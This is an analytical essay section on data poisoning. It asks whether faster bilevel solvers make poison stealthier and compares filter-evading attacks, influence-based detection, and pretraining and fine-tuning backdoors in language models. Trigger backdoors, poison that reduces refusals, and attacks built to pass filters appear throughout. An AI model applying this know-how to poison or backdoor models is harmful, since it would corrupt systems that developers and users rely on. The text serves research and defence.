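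## Would faster solvers make poisoned data harder to detect?

If the attacker's constraints don't account for detection, a better solver may find poison that is easier to detect. Attackers who plan for a victim's filters can get past them. In the most relevant experiments, though, their success depended heavily on how they formulated the problem, and the most direct bilevel solver did worst.

### Three kinds of stealth

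Poison can evade a person inspecting the training data, a statistical filter, or someone testing the finished model. Each kind of stealth changes a different part of the attacker's optimization problem.

To fool people, the attacker keeps the labels correct and limits how much each example may change. Both constraints restrict the set of allowed changes, $\Delta$. The 2025 attack with exact hypergradients used neither.

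A statistical filter gives every training example an anomaly score $s(x,y)$ and removes the examples that score above a threshold $\tau$. The score might be an example's distance from the average of its class, or a trained model's loss on it. An attacker who expects the filter adds the constraint that every poisoned example must score below $\tau$.

To keep the model's ordinary behaviour normal, the attacker adds the loss on clean validation data to the objective. For a targeted or backdoor attack, the three requirements together give

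$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; L(\mathcal V_t,\theta^\star)+\lambda\,L(\mathcal V,\theta^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,y)<\tau\ \text{ for every poison } (x,y).$$

As before, $\theta^\star$ comes from training on the poisoned data. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about preserving normal behaviour. An indiscriminate attack cannot include the term weighted by $\lambda$, because it aims to raise the loss on clean data. Cinà and colleagues therefore consider such attacks infeasible when a customer outsources training and checks the finished model's accuracy.

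Poisoned data can evade one kind of detection but not another. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that correctly labelled poisons can fool human experts and still be statistical outliers. Their own poisons passed automatic filters, but a person might have noticed wrong labels.

### What stealth costs the attacker

A filter can only reduce the set of poisons an attacker can choose from, so the best attack that passes the filter does no more damage than the best attack without one, however good the solver is.

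In the ridge example, the attacker could choose any label between $-2$ and 4, and the best choice, $-2$, gave a validation loss of 0.16. Suppose the victim discards any example at $x=1$ whose label is more than 1.5 away from the correct value of 1. The lowest label the attacker can then use is $-0.5$, which gives a loss of 0.06, and even a perfect solver could not find a more damaging one.

Constraints can also add computation. If a gradient step takes a poison outside the limits, the attacker has to find the nearest allowed point, which can itself be an optimisation problem. Text features are often word counts, which must be whole numbers, and rounding a poison to whole numbers may push it over the filter's threshold.

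The victim usually fits the filter to the poisoned data, which adds another complication. Suppose the victim in the ridge example doesn't know the correct label and compares each label at $x=1$ with the average there. A poison labelled $-2$ and the clean example labelled 1 average $-0.5$. Both labels are 1.5 away from that average, so the filter keeps both. An exact solver would have to track how the poison changes the filter as well as the model. If the anomaly score is a trained model's loss, the solver would have to differentiate through training for the constraint as well as the objective.

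To keep the model behaving normally on clean data, an attacker can add the clean validation loss to the outer objective. Implicit differentiation solves one linear system for the gradient of the whole objective, so the added loss requires only one more ordinary gradient. The attacker may still have to try several values of $\lambda$.

### Trading damage for stealth

Faster solvers might make poisoned data harder to detect, because an attacker with a better optimiser could do the same damage with fewer poisoned examples or smaller changes to them.

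Some evidence suggests that this trade works for visible changes. On CIFAR-100, gradient matching with SAPA succeeded almost as often with a pixel limit of 8 as ordinary gradient matching did with a limit of 16. On CIFAR-10, the trade was much worse. But SAPA changes the attacker's objective rather than computing a more accurate hypergradient.

Comparisons of solvers under a limit on visible changes give mixed results. MetaPoison gained little from longer unrolling, but the choice of solver mattered a lot for unlearnable examples, which require slight changes to every image.

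The last step of the argument is weaker, because a smaller change to the pixels does not always produce a smaller change in what a filter measures. Cinà and colleagues note that small changes to an image can produce large changes in a deep network's internal features. A filter that compares features may therefore catch a poisoned image that looks unaltered to a person.

Using fewer poisons also has a drawback for the attacker, because each one must have a larger effect. If 500 poisons lower the attacker's loss by 5 in total, each contributes 0.01 on average, while 50 poisons would have to contribute 0.1 each. The 50 are harder to find by inspecting a random sample of the data, but easier to find by measuring how much each example affects the model.

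Without a constraint on anomaly scores, better optimisation may push poisoned points towards the edges of the data, where the bilevel objective was highest in the illustration from the Beta Poisoning paper. An outlier filter would then detect them more easily.

### Attacks computed against data filters

Koh and colleagues tested attacks that plan for filters. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The victim applied one of five filters, each removing the most anomalous 5% of every class, and then trained a support vector machine. The filters' measures included an example's distance from its class average, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and its loss under a model trained on all the data. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, but had to prepare for all five filters at once.

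The filters blocked the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested, none of which was designed to evade them. Despite the filters, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron dataset, which had about 4,100 training emails. On 25,000 IMDB film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, they raised the error rate from 12% to 29%.

Three attacks approximated the bilevel problem in different ways:

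- The *influence attack* is the most direct. It follows hypergradients from implicit differentiation and moves any poison that breaks a constraint back to the nearest allowed point.
- The *KKT attack* first chooses parameters with a high test error, then looks for poison that makes training end there. Gradient Canceling later used the same idea for neural networks. The name refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained problem.
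- The *min-max attack* replaces the test loss with the training loss. Attacker and victim then push the same function in opposite directions, and the attacker needs no hypergradient.

The table compares them on the Enron data. The error rates are for whichever filter worked best against each attack. In the last column, the attacker didn't know the test data, so they optimised the poison against the training data.

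| Attack | Time to reach 17% error | Final error | Final error, test data unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 286 minutes, with a GPU | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 27 seconds | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 28 minutes | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The influence attack was the slowest and did the least damage. Computing products with the inverse Hessian took most of its running time, and the IMDB dataset was too large for it. A faster solver for the same problem would clearly have helped.

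This comes close to testing different solvers under the same stealth constraint, except that the KKT and min-max attacks included the loss-based filter among their constraints, while the influence attack included only two filters based on class averages. The KKT and min-max attacks were also faster because they solved convex problems instead of computing the hypergradient, which the victim's linear model made possible, so their advantage doesn't show what a more accurate hypergradient would add.

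Other results suggest that detection depends on how the attack problem is formulated. Koh and colleagues had coordinated the poisoned points so that each looked normal among the others. When they removed this coordination and an improved treatment of word counts, the influence attack could not raise the error above 11% against two of the filters. Without a constraint that kept the poisoned points' loss low, the min-max attack raised the error to only 10.0% against the loss-based filter. Each weakened attack still used the same basic solver as its full version.

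Koh and colleagues repeatedly refitted the filter during the influence attack to account for the poison's effect on it. With 3% poison, this raised the error by only a few percentage points, because that amount barely moves the class averages. Refitting increased the damage from 1.1 to 7.5 points with 30% poison, on a task with two kinds of handwritten digit.

An attack's ability to evade filters can overfit to the surrogate model, just as the damage it does can. When the victim trained with a different algorithm or loss function, the attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the loss-based filter prevented much of the damage. That filter depends on the victim's model, so the attacker has to guess the model correctly to predict which examples the filter will remove. The attacks were also weaker on two image datasets where earlier research had proved that filters limit the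 possible damage.

These experiments contradict a common assumption behind data filters. Cinà and colleagues describe it as the idea that poison must differ from the other data to affect training, so it will show up as an outlier. Koh and colleagues found that a group of poisons can be harmful even if no single poison looks unusual.

### What is known about optimised backdoors

The survey's evidence for greater stealth came from backdoors, but some of the bilevel-inspired attacks it cites include stealth in the objective. LIRA trains a network to generate triggers that are both effective and invisible, and another attack penalises visible triggers. An attack that uses a fixed sticker as its trigger has no such term, so its weaker record against defences may be due to the objective as much as to the solver.

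The survey also lists no data filters tested on bilevel backdoors, so its evidence that these backdoors resist defences must come from other kinds of defence, such as those that inspect or repair the trained model.

Cinà and colleagues separately list four attacks that broke existing defences, one by Koh and colleagues and three that use backdoors. According to the survey's short descriptions, the backdoor attacks succeeded by penalising detectable trigger patterns or by adding examples that made the poisoned data look more like clean data. All four attacks changed the attacker's objective, constraints or data, and the backdoor attacks tended to break the same defences.

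A strong backdoor can also leave signs in the model's behaviour. The survey cites evidence that a model's output becomes unusually stable when the trigger is present, because the output no longer depends on the rest of the image. The Neural Cleanse defence uses this by searching for a small pattern that makes the model misclassify a whole batch of images. This search is an optimisation problem for the defender, and a more reliable trigger may be easier to reconstruct.

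### Patterns that optimisation leaves behind

Poisons that come from the same objective tend to resemble each other. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied Beta Poisoning, the shortcut that places mislabelled examples in the middle of another class. They found that the poisons lay very close together, near the average of the class they imitated.

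They built four tests from this pattern. One flags examples that are unusually close to their neighbours. Two others flag examples that are too close to the average of the opposite class, using either a fixed distance or automatic clustering. The last compares the labels of an example's nearest neighbours with the labels in a wider neighbourhood. Each cell in the table gives precision (the share of flagged examples that were poison), then recall (the share of all poisons that the test flagged).

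| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to neighbours | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96.6% |
| Distance to opposite class, fixed | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Distance to opposite class, clustering | 100% / 100% | 95.2% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% |
| Neighbours' labels | 54.5% / 100% | 61.9% / 98.0% | 39.3% / 95.0% |

Three of the tests found nearly all the poison with few or no false positives. The fourth also found nearly all of it, but on MNIST it flagged about a fifth of the clean images, many of them in sparse regions or near the boundary between the classes.

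These conditions favoured the defender. The attacker used a 20% poisoning rate, so there were many poisons to form a dense group, and the data had only two classes. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose each test's settings to maximise its accuracy, which a defender could not do without already knowing which examples were poison. Two of the tests also require the defender to know which class the attacker imitated. The attacker did not try to evade the tests.

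Beta Poisoning does not solve the bilevel problem, so attacks from better solvers may not share its weakness. But the results show that a filter can catch poison because it is too typical. An attacker who avoids outlier filters by keeping poisons close together may create the kind of dense group that these tests detect. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave open whether their tests work against other attacks.

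### Finding poisons by their influence

A defender can use the hypergradient to look for training examples that make the model worse. In the defender's bilevel problem, the unknowns are the examples' weights in the training loss, and the outer objective is the loss on data the defender trusts. The 2017 work on influence functions applied the same mathematics both to poisoning and to finding the training examples that influenced a prediction.

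In the ridge example with the poison labelled $-2$, the defender can calculate how fast the validation loss changes when each example gets slightly more weight. The rate is about $-0.05$ for the clean point $(1,1)$, $-0.19$ for the clean point $(2,2)$, and $+0.20$ for the poison. Only the poison raises the loss, but $(2,2)$ lowers it almost as fast, so a defender who looks only at the size of the rate could easily confuse the two.

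*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) used influence scores to find poison in data for fine-tuning summarisation models. The attacker edited some summaries to reverse their sentiment, add toxic content, change a fact or introduce social bias. A language model wrote the factual and bias edits, and no solver optimised any of the poison.

The method ranks the training examples by the size of their influence on 1,000 clean validation documents and keeps the top 20%. It then checks these candidates for signs of tampering, such as a negative summary of a positive document. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the top 20% contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the type of edit, compared with the 20% expected from a random selection of the same size.

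After the second stage, precision was 86% to 96%, so 4% to 14% of the flagged examples were false positives. The paper's recall figure of 84% to 94% cannot be a share of all the poisons, because the first stage had already missed 14% to 29% of them. If it is a share of the poisons that reached the second stage, the whole method found roughly 60% to 80% of all the poisons.

An attacker can weaken the method by using poisons with less influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence, average recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. An attacker with a good hypergradient could in principle add a limit on influence to the optimization problem, as Koh and colleagues did with anomaly scores. But limiting influence might reduce the damage more than limiting distance from an average, because influence is more closely related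 to the damage.

Better estimates seem to help defenders too. Thota and Nilizadeh used a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian, then adjusted the model to undo the effect of the flagged examples. This removed the unwanted behaviour in 85% of cases, versus 68% with an older estimate that compares gradients from several stages of training and does not use the Hessian.

Poison can also have side effects that routine tests miss. The poisoned summarisation models kept normal scores on the standard quality measure, but copied more sentences from the source. They were also more likely to leave out a document's opening sentences after small changes to the wording. Thota and Nilizadeh measured this tendency with a sensitivity score, which averaged 3.0 for clean models and between 8.2 and 10.9 for models with 10% to 50% poison. A threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups without false positives,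 but the paper's rule for setting the threshold gives 6.0, and about one clean model in twenty would exceed that.

### Who gains more from a faster hypergradient?

The defender needs far fewer hypergradients than the attacker. An attacker computes a new one after every update to the poison, usually with more training in between, while a defender can score every example once, using a single trained model. Thota and Nilizadeh computed the influence scores for the smaller summarisation models in 14 minutes on one GPU, and for the larger ones in about three hours. Faster methods would make such checks practical for larger datasets and models.

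Defenders can also run the attack themselves. Koh and colleagues conclude that a filter needs to be tested against poison designed to evade it. With a fast solver, defenders can search for poison that passes a filter before anyone relies on that filter, and repeat the search whenever the filter changes.

Victims can limit the influence of poisoned data without detecting it. Cinà and colleagues report that differentially private training can weaken indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. They also say that some bilevel attacks still need more testing against defences that change the training procedure.

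The attacker's one lasting advantage is knowing the goal of the attack. A defender must choose validation data without knowing which inputs the attacker cares about. A targeted poison may strongly affect the model's output for one photograph but hardly affect the loss on a general validation set, especially if the attacker's objective includes keeping that loss low. The poison's influence score on that set would then be low even if the defender computed it exactly.

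The defender also needs some clean data. For defenders who have none, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest treating low-influence training examples as clean. But in their test with evenly spread poisons, a third of the poisons had low influence, so this method could put poison into the data the defender trusts.

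## Do these results carry over to language-model training?

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers that train in minutes or hours. Language models make the bilevel problem harder in several ways. One is that text is discrete. A language model reads it as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used a list of 49,136 tokens, which allows about $10^{1201}$ different passages of 256 tokens. They call an exact search for the best passage intractable.

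Developers also pretrain a large model only once because each run is expensive, so an attacker can't see the result and try again. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the poison on it beforehand. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, assume less. Their attacker has a similar model and a sample of similar data, but no control over the order of the documents or over later training.

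That later training is another difference, because it usually uses data the attacker has never seen. Fendley and colleagues use *persistence* to mean how well an attack's effect lasts under new conditions, such as further training on clean data. To optimise for persistence, the attacker would have to include every later stage in the inner problem.

### What would direct optimisation cost?

If each REPLAY hypergradient takes about as much computation as five training runs, an attacker who updates the poison 50 times needs about as much computation as 250 training runs. The table applies this figure to models of different sizes.

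| Model | One training run | 250 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 8 GPU-hours | 2,000 GPU-hours |
| 360 million parameters | 32 GPU-hours | 8,000 GPU-hours |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 128 GPU-hours | 32,000 GPU-hours |
| 13 billion parameters | about 14,000 GPU-hours | about 3.6 million GPU-hours |

The times for the first three models come from Bouaziz and colleagues, who deliberately trained them on little data. The last row is an extrapolation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on about 52 billion tokens, which took roughly nine hours on four machines, or 288 GPU-hours if each machine had eight GPUs. The largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has 13 billion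 parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which requires about 50 times as much computation.

With 1,000 GPUs, 3.6 million GPU-hours would take five months. This is probably an underestimate, because differentiating a training step takes more computation than performing it, and 50 updates may be too few. MetaPoison used 60 and gradient matching used 250. Storage is a smaller problem. One saved state of the largest model, including the optimiser's running averages, takes about 156 gigabytes, so the 40 states that REPLAY might keep would take about 6.2 terabytes of disk space.

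The attacker would therefore need about 250 times as much computation as the victim to influence a single model, and would still have to guess its training data and settings. A faster solver would have to cut the attack's computation by a factor of more than about 250 to make the attack take less than the victim's training.

### Optimising text on smaller models

An attacker can avoid most of this by computing the poison on a small model, but then the attack works only if the poison transfers to the target model. Bouaziz and colleagues tested this transfer with gradient matching, which also avoids the full bilevel problem. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset find out whether someone had trained on it. Their poison teaches a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data.

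Gradient steps can't directly adjust discrete tokens, so they replaced each token with a set of probabilities for all the tokens it could be. After 200 updates, they sampled actual tokens from these probabilities. They then trained new models from different random starts on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned.

Success was measured by counting the secret tokens among a model's most likely predictions and calculating the probability of getting that count by chance. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this probability was about $10^{-55}$, and the poison did not lower performance on standard benchmarks.

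This is overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect, but it doesn't mean the model would usually produce the secret response. In a test with four secrets, each with a one-token response, the probability falls to $3\times10^{-14}$ if the model ranks each response token among its 20 most likely predictions, even if some other token is the most likely one every time.

The transfer results also look less impressive as counts. When the victim had 135 million parameters, poisons computed on surrogate models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters gave probabilities of about $8\times10^{-4}$, $2\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-11}$, which correspond to one, two and three of the four secret tokens being among the ten most likely predictions. Each step up in surrogate size therefore added only one token.

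An attacker who wants to save computation needs poison made on a small model to work on a large one. Bouaziz and colleagues report that their poisons transferred between models of different sizes and that larger models were more sensitive to poison. Both findings would help such an attacker, but all the models used the same tokens and training recipe, and the largest was only about ten times the size of the smallest.

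Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data worked better than any optimised poison. The optimised poisons had the advantage of keeping the target behaviour out of the data, where the victim might have found it. But they read like random strings of words, and an ordinary text-quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not limit how strange the text could become, so a better solver for the same objective would not necessarily make it more natural. They also did not test whether the poisoning effect survives later training.

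### Small edits to existing documents

Infusion, a method by Rosser and colleagues, changes documents already in the training data. It uses influence functions with a refined version of the KFAC approximation to select 100 training examples and calculate how to alter them. These calculations use only one trained model, so Infusion needs much less computation than unrolling.

They first tested it on CIFAR-10, altering 100 of 45,000 training images to make a small network assign a chosen class to a particular test image. They ran 2,000 experiments, one for each combination of 200 test images and ten classes. The probability of the chosen class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average. The chosen class was the network's top prediction in 10% of experiments before the attack and 37% after. In the 1,800 experiments where it wasn't already the top prediction, the attack succeeded 547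 times, or 30%.

The victim in these experiments started from the attacker's own model after nine epochs and trained for only one more. When Rosser and colleagues repeated more of the training, the effect generally weakened. The attacker computes influence estimates at one set of parameters, and they become less reliable as the victim moves further from those parameters. Poisons transferred between two network designs, but weakly and inconsistently.

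Results for language were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues trained an 8-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. They then changed about 10% of the tokens in each of 100 documents and repeated the last 1,000 training steps, aiming to make the model predict one animal's name where another belonged. Across 90 pairs of animals, the intended name usually gained more probability than the names of unrelated animals, but the top prediction changed at only 0.1% of the tested positions. In another test, on small models that encrypted text with a simple cipher, the attack could not overcome the models' confidence in the right answer.

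Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that Infusion reliably changes behaviour only in image models, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later made the same point. Rosser's team also sees no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or later training. They think Infusion is weaker in language models because the curvature approximation has errors and discrete tokens are hard to search over. If so, a better solver should help. But the language experiment also altered a smaller share of the data and used a different task, so the comparison with images can't show how much of the weakness is due to the solver.

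### Fine-tuning

Direct optimisation is more practical for fine-tuning because the runs are short and the attacker may have the public model that the victim starts from. One pass through 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 313 steps. Even 250 such runs take only about 78,000 steps.

Luo and colleagues tested how much gradients help in choosing which examples to change, though they did not optimise text in this way. For four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses but kept the questions. Their main goal was to make a model more or less likely to decline questions that have no reliable answer.

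Deleting or reweighting the selected examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the model's behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and had a larger effect than rewriting the responses in random examples. The new responses came from a set of templates, so the gradients determined only which examples to change.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. The table gives average scores across five safety benchmarks, where higher means safer.

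| Change to the fine-tuning data | Examples chosen by influence | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Responses rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Responses rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The influence figures are for the examples estimated to help refusal most. Rewriting random examples did nearly three-quarters as much damage as rewriting these. Choosing examples by influence mattered more for making the model safer, where rewriting random ones had no benefit. The safer model did much worse on a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

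Rewriting and Infusion use similar influence estimates, but rewriting changes an example's meaning substantially, while Infusion makes small changes that follow the gradient. Rewriting worked far better, though Luo and colleagues altered a larger share of the data and tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Rewriting also makes the target behaviour easy to see in the data, which Infusion is designed to avoid.

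The failure of reweighting suggests that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining language models. Driss and colleagues, however, improved reward models by reweighting examples with gradients taken through segments of training. The two studies had different goals, but the contrast suggests that the influence-function approximation may be at fault and that more accurate hypergradients could help in fine-tuning.

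### Backdoors without optimisation

Simple poison has worked on much larger models than any of these optimised attacks has. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

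The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, Souly and colleagues compared the *perplexity* of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

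The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models. For this behaviour, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

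But producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour. The model doesn't have to understand the request or do anything useful for the attacker, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to test a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

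The attack needed more poisons when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the amount of clean data again made little difference. This behaviour is more complex, but the experiments don't show that 250 documents in the pretraining data would be enough to produce it.

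### When does the amount of clean data matter?

The ridge example shows why clean data may not dilute a backdoor. Suppose the training set contains nine poisons at $x=1$, each with the label $-2$ and a trigger. The model has a separate parameter for the trigger, with the same penalty as the slope. If the training set also contains the two clean points, the trained model predicts $-1.75$ at $x=1$ with the trigger. With 2,000 clean points instead, it predicts $-1.70$. The clean examples never contain the trigger, so they can't correct the parameter that responds to it.

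Clean data can outweigh poison that has no trigger. If the nine poisons have no mark, the prediction at $x=1$ is $-0.87$ with two clean points and 0.99 with 2,000. The correct value is 1. A language model is far more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that an attacker needs a larger share of the data to change common behaviour than to add a response to a rare trigger.

The experiments of Graf and colleagues fall between these cases. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained a small share of poison. The poison was written in the style of public online discussion and favoured one of two competing companies or products. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to text that favoured the attacker's choice. The poison used no special trigger, but its subject was narrow enough that most clean documents would not have mentioned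 it.

When 0.01% of the tokens were poisoned, the smallest model's preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. The 709-million-parameter model's preference shifted by 11.1 points when only 0.001% were poisoned. Larger models trained on more data, so both models had seen roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. The shifts differed more between other models that had seen similar numbers of poisoned tokens. The 150-million-parameter model's preference shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model's shifted by 11.2 points after about 520,000.

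Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied damage to a model's general quality instead. They compared models pretrained on partly corrupted data with matching models trained on clean data. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $a$ was not a whole number. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training and with the size of the model.

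This is surprising because a simple argument gives $a=2$. If the trained parameters respond smoothly to the poison, a small share $\varepsilon$ of poison moves them by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it increases with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent can be fractional only if this smoothness fails in some way.

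They propose that it comes from rare examples that carry a lot of information. Suppose training limits the effect of any single example to $\tau$. A low limit discards information from rare clean examples, which causes an error proportional to $\tau^{-\beta}$. A high limit lets each poison do more, which causes an error proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two errors balance at $\tau=\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and the damage is then proportional to

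$$\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the exponent is 1, so halving the share of poison halves the damage. Under the smooth argument, the same reduction would cut the damage to a quarter.

In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved, the exponent also depended on how much data there was per parameter. For one distribution of rare examples, it is 0.6 when data and parameters grow together and about 1.33 when data is plentiful. If a victim removed 99% of the poison, the damage would fall by a factor of about 16 in the first case and 460 in the second. Under the smooth argument, it would fall by a factor of 10,000, so a victim who relied on that argument could be far too optimistic about imperfect filtering.

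The link to real language models is still a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the limit $\tau$, because the model has not finished learning along the flattest directions of the loss. Their experiments used a larger share of poisoned data than most attack studies and did not test backdoors, so they don't show how optimisation would change $C$ or $a$.

### What survives later training?

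Even if poison affects the pretrained model, later training can remove the effect. Souly and colleagues took models that had the language-switching backdoor and trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they found no clear rule, and backdoors that were equally successful at first could last for different lengths of time.

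Graf and colleagues tested instruction tuning with clean data. The table shows how many percentage points the preference changed, relative to a clean model of the same size, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
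| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. With a less conspicuous style of poison, the largest model kept none of the effect. But the comparison used only 20 test pairs for each of three topics, so differences of a point or two are uncertain. All the models also got the same instruction tuning, and other tuning recipes might remove more or less of the effect.

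By contrast, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that in AI agents, unoptimised poison from pretraining survived clean later training, and that the attack succeeded more often on larger models. Larger models are therefore not always better at forgetting poison. An attacker who tests poison on a small model might overestimate how long one effect lasts on a larger model and underestimate how long another does.

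### Which goals might need a solver?

For simple backdoors, a better solver would save the attacker little. If it reduced the number of documents needed from 250 to 25, the attacker would have 225 fewer to place but would have to compute the remaining 25, which could take far more resources than placing the other 225. Needing fewer documents would matter more if the victim checked sources carefully or limited how much text it accepted from each one.

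Changing a pretrained model's preference on a narrow subject doesn't require optimisation either, though making the change last through later training might require it, at least where ordinary poison fades. Rosser and colleagues suggest extending influence functions to the whole training process, so that an attacker could search for poison that survives it. The attacker would need a good approximation of the later training stages, and no result so far shows that such a search would do better than carefully written text.

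Optimisation is most clearly useful when the attacker must keep the target behaviour out of the training data. Winter Soldier did this at a small scale, but with text that filters easily catch. Constraining the text to be readable might weaken the attack. Graf and colleagues found that when a language model rewrote the training data, less natural forms of poison lost their effect, while about two-thirds of the claims in poison meant to change beliefs survived. Such rewriting would probably most weaken text that works only as an exact sequence of tokens.

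Doing large indiscriminate damage to a language model might also depend on optimising the poison, because clean data competes with it. Engstrom and colleagues used exact hypergradients to damage an image classifier far more than earlier attacks had, but nobody has shown a comparable gain in language-model pretraining.
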